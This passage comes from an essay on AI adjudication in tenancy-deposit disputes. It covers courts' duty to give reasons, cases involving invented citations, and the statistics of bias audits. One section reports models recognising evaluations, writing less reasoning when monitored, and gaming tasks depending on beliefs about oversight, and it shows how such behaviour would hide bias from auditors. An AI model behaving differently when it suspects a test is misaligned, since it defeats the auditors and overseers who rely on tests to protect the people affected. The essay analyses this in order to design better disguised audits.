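Human judges' written reasons can also omit what swayed them. Sympathy influenced the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment, but a judge who wrote "I found him likeable" would risk an appeal. People may not even know their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reports an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

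No one has shown that a model's stated reasons are a worse guide to what caused its decision than a judge's are. A model is also easier to test, because an auditor can change a detail, such as the order of the options, and run it again. But a judge signs the reasons, has to stand by them in the next case, and can lose the job if they turn out to be a sham.

### The duty to give reasons

*FJL v TGO*, a July 2026 case in the High Court of South Africa, shows why courts insist on reasons anyway. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ruled that they should stay and that the order should apply while the father appealed. His lawyers then found eleven errors in the judge's citations. One case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", appeared in five paragraphs and did not exist. Both sides agreed that no lawyer in the case had supplied the false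 references.

Three judges upheld the order, and two of them declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case but made no finding because the acting judge had not yet been heard. If she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to a hearing before a court. She couldn't, so her remarks are not a binding ruling on AI judges.

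Opperman drew on the Constitutional Court to explain why judges must give reasons. Through a written judgment, the parties and the public can learn why a case came out as it did, and the duty to write one "curbs arbitrary judicial decisions". She added that law must be verifiable, so that other people can find the sources and check them.

A model's written opinion can serve some of the purposes of giving reasons. Readers can check its citations and logic whether or not they caused the verdict, and the family can use them to decide whether to appeal. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Quebec Superior Court valued reasons partly for that purpose when it set aside an arbitrator's award in 2026 because he had relied on AI to draft it. It is more doubtful that having to give reasons would keep a model from deciding arbitrarily. A human judge sometimes changes sides after finding that an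 opinion can't honestly be written. The models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study could argue soundly for either side of the same appeal, so having to justify one result constrains them little.

Courts also disagree about whether it matters what caused a decision. Opperman reconsidered the school dispute using real law and reached the same result. She quoted a ruling from earlier that month in which the Supreme Court of India held that a decision relying on invented precedents is no decision at all, even if the precedents didn't affect the outcome. The Indian rule is harsh on a party who deserved to win, but it means the court doesn't have to work out what the judge was thinking.

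In both the South African and the Quebec cases, people suspected AI only because of false citations. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell without such mistakes, and it will get harder as models make fewer of them. The legal test doesn't help much. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an award for an arbitrator as a trainee. The losing party sued, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award and said the test was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. The parties can't tell that from the award, and the same is true with the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. A scheme that openly uses a model and keeps a record is easier to audit than a judge who uses one in private.

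### How many cases an audit takes

One family's case can't show whether tenants called Khan generally do worse. For that, an auditor has to compare many verdicts. Suppose tenants with English names win 50 per cent of the time and tenants with Pakistani names 45 per cent. The usual standard allows a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and demands an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. These correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the cases needed per group:

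n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

That makes 3,120 cases. A human adjudicator who decided 20 a week would need three years. A model could decide them all overnight, and at an assumed 10 pence per run it would cost £312. By comparison, an experiment with 60 judges, 30 on each version of a case, could reliably detect only gaps of about 34 percentage points or more.

Testing the same file under both names takes even fewer runs, because it removes most of the differences between cases. If the name changes 15 per cent of verdicts, 10 per cent against the Khans and 5 per cent in their favour, the auditor needs about 470 pairs.

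Smaller effects take far more cases to detect, about 39,000 per group for a gap of one percentage point. An auditor who tests twenty features at the usual standard should also expect one false alarm even if the model is fair. A stricter threshold that guards against this raises the 1,560 cases to about 2,970 for each feature. An auditor can run that many cases through a model but could not realistically put them to a bench of human judges, so Kleinberg and colleagues' argument holds up very well here.

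### Models that recognise the test

All this assumes that the model treats test cases like real ones, but it may recognise a test from the way the auditor writes. According to 凤凰网's report on UK AISI's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the episodes of one pre-release test. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

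A model can wonder whether it is being tested without behaving differently. But *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affected whether it gamed a task.

An audit can miss most of a model's bias if the model recognises the tests. Suppose a model has a true gap of 5 points against the Khans but treats everyone alike in the 80 per cent of test files that it recognises as tests. The auditor will measure a gap of about 1 point. A test with 1,560 cases per group would detect a gap that small less than one time in ten, so the auditor would probably report that the model was fair. In general, if the model recognises a share r of the tests and treats everyone alike in those, the audit measures only (1 − r) of the true gap.

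Most of the evidence on whether models recognize tests comes from safety tests, where a model has the chance to cheat or break out of a restricted environment. Models may be less likely to suspect a test when the decisions are routine. They rarely recognized Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised comparison of job applicants as a test, so an auditor of a deposit scheme should copy that design. The auditor would change the names on real past files and send them through the live system among ordinary disputes. The operator has to agree to this in advance without knowing which files are the tests.

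### Having the model write the rule

A scheme could avoid much of this trouble by having the model draft a rule instead of deciding cases. People would check the draft, and ordinary software would apply it. The rule for carpets might be that a mark is fair wear and tear if it lies within a metre of a doorway, the tenancy lasted at least 18 months and there is no evidence of a spill. Otherwise the tenant would pay the amount set by the apportionment formula. Under this rule, the family with the carpet would pay nothing.

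An auditor can easily answer all four questions about such a rule. Anyone can confirm which rule applied and work through it again, and the cause of a verdict is whichever condition the case met or failed. Two cases with the same findings always get the same result. A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, and software can check every one. The drafters have to keep the rule short, though, because thirty conditions would give more than a billion combinations.

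The model's hidden reasons matter much less here, since any lean towards landlords has to appear somewhere in the text, though people still have to spot it. A condition that accepted only dated photographs as evidence would look neutral but favour landlords, because letting agents routinely take dated photographs and tenants often don't. Before adopting the draft, the scheme could apply it to a thousand old disputes, see who gains compared with the original awards, and invite tenants' and landlords' groups to object.

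Somebody also has to decide whether there is evidence of a spill. If a language model does that, its sensitivity to wording and presentation matters again, but only for that one short finding.

The larger drawback is that someone must now foresee every case, when a language model was attractive because nobody had to. A tenant who uses a wheelchair may wear a track across the middle of the room, well over a metre from any door. The rule would make her pay, though most adjudicators, and probably most language models, would treat this as ordinary use. Either party should therefore be able to ask for a human adjudicator, and the scheme can use those requests to find the conditions that need rewriting.
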